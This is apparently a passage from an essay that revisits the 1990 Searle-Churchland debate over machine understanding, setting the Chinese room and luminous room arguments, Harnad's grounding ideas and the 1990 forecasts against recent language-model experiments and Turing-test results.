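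Balestriero and LeCun then needed just 10 pairs of examples to fit a map between a text model and a model of physical simulations. A language model that used the map to answer open questions about new simulations scored 66.2, compared with 51.3 for the best vision-language model fine-tuned on the same pairs. The language model scored 36.4 when they gave it random descriptions instead of the ones the map picked out. They used a few hundred more pairs to choose their settings, but Harnad's idea that a small stock of directly grounded words could support all the others still looks more practical than it did in 1990.

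These experiments change one detail of the Chinese room. Searle says nothing in the room would let him learn what the symbols mean. In the transformer room, he has a table of vectors that shows which tokens resemble which. If he also had a table for English, he might be able to match the two and compile a dictionary. Jha and colleagues note that earlier researchers had done this with word vectors in different languages. With the dictionary, he would learn some Chinese, but only because he already knew English. He needs none of this to produce the answers, so he could still run the program without understanding it.

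This evidence supports McCarthy fairly well. Searle's claim of unlimited readings fails for sensible readings of a large body of text, at least when the candidates are other codes trained on similar material. For unusual material such as medical records, and for matches between text and images, the structure that today's methods can find narrows the possible readings much less. All of these methods also need a second code to compare with the first, so none discovers what a code is about from that code alone.

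### The luminous room with a bigger magnet

In the luminous room, the man's waves are invisible because their frequency is too low. The growth of language models may seem to follow the same pattern. Small networks such as NETtalk would have lacked visible understanding because they were too small, and understanding would have become apparent as engineers increased the scale.

Scale is a better counterpart to frequency than speed was, because a model with a thousand times more weights runs a different program, which could matter. But physicists can predict which waves people will see, while no theory predicts how many weights a model needs in order to understand. It is also unclear whether a small model understands faintly, as the man's magnet shines faintly. If computation had no more to do with meaning than a ringing bell has to do with light, a model's growth would be irrelevant.

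Fluent behaviour is not enough to show that a machine has a mind. Searle gave the Chinese room perfect fluency from the start, and the Churchlands agreed with him that passing the Turing test is not sufficient. Harnad distrusts the impression that a fluent machine makes because, throughout human evolution, only humans could hold a conversation, so people have no "cheater protections" against something that talks without feeling. The 1860s audience in the Churchlands' thought experiment missed light that was present. If Harnad is right, people today could easily make the opposite mistake and see a mind in a machine that has none. Harnad says his own confidence that language models feel nothing rests on empathy, and one of Claude's replies contains a good objection to this. Human empathy evolved before there were any talking machines, so it may be as unreliable when it leads people to deny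 that machines have feelings as when it leads them to believe that they do.

Hertz's waves were good evidence because he could measure their properties without seeing them. The equivalent for meaning would be a theory that predicts what a system's internal states are about and gets the known cases right, including cases where the system is mistaken. When a coyote sees fresh dirt, its internal state is about a gopher, not the dirt. Text plays the same role for a language model as the dirt does for the coyote. For example, people often write that humans use only 10% of their brains, which is false. A theory of meaning should predict whether a given state in the model tracks what people write or what is true. Researchers could then test that prediction by changing the state and observing which answers change.

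The matching experiments supply a small part of such evidence. In them, a code learned only from text shares some structure with a code learned only from images. This is a little like Maxwell's discovery that the speed he had calculated from electrical measurements was close to the measured speed of light. Maxwell's number, however, matched a property of light, which was what he wanted to explain. The two codes match each other, but nobody has yet matched either one with a property found only in meaningful thoughts.

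### The forecasts of 1990

The Churchlands expected classical AI to fail and brainlike networks to succeed at much of what it had failed to do, and they were right about performance. Language models now hold open-ended conversations, write software and prove new theorems. They routinely pick out the relevant facts in a conversation, which neither classical programs nor the networks of 1990 could do. Turing had guessed that by 2000 interrogators would mistake a machine for the human in about 30% of five-minute tests. In the five-minute tests that Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran in 2025, interrogators took GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of games when it was instructed to adopt a humanlike persona.

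The Churchlands were less accurate about the details. They expected the advantage to come from machines built like brains, but the networks that succeeded run as programs on digital chips, and the most successful design has almost no feedback connections. Classical researchers had inferred from Church's thesis that an ordinary computer with the right program could hold a conversation. They were right about that, but wrong to think that people could write the program as a set of explicit rules. The Churchlands also expected networks to leave tasks with a great many repeated steps to conventional machines. This has largely held up, since a model that needs a long calculation can use its harness to run an ordinary program.

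The Churchlands' description of rule-governed symbol manipulation as a skill that a network "may or may not learn to display" has held up better. Language models learned enough of this skill from examples to do algebra and write code, which are among the most rule-governed things people do.

Searle granted from the beginning that a program might pass the Turing test, and his argument never depended on computers performing badly. In 2011, after IBM's Watson beat two champions at the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, he wrote in *The Wall Street Journal* that Watson had not understood the questions and did not know that it had won. The same reasoning applies to language models, because they too are programs running on digital computers, regardless of how their weights were set. Neither their success nor their remaining mistakes are therefore evidence for or against his argument.

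The Churchlands wrote in 1990 that nobody yet knew how the brain manages meaning, and they expected researchers to find out by studying brains and networks. Engineers have since built machines that can talk about almost anything, without first learning how the brain does this.
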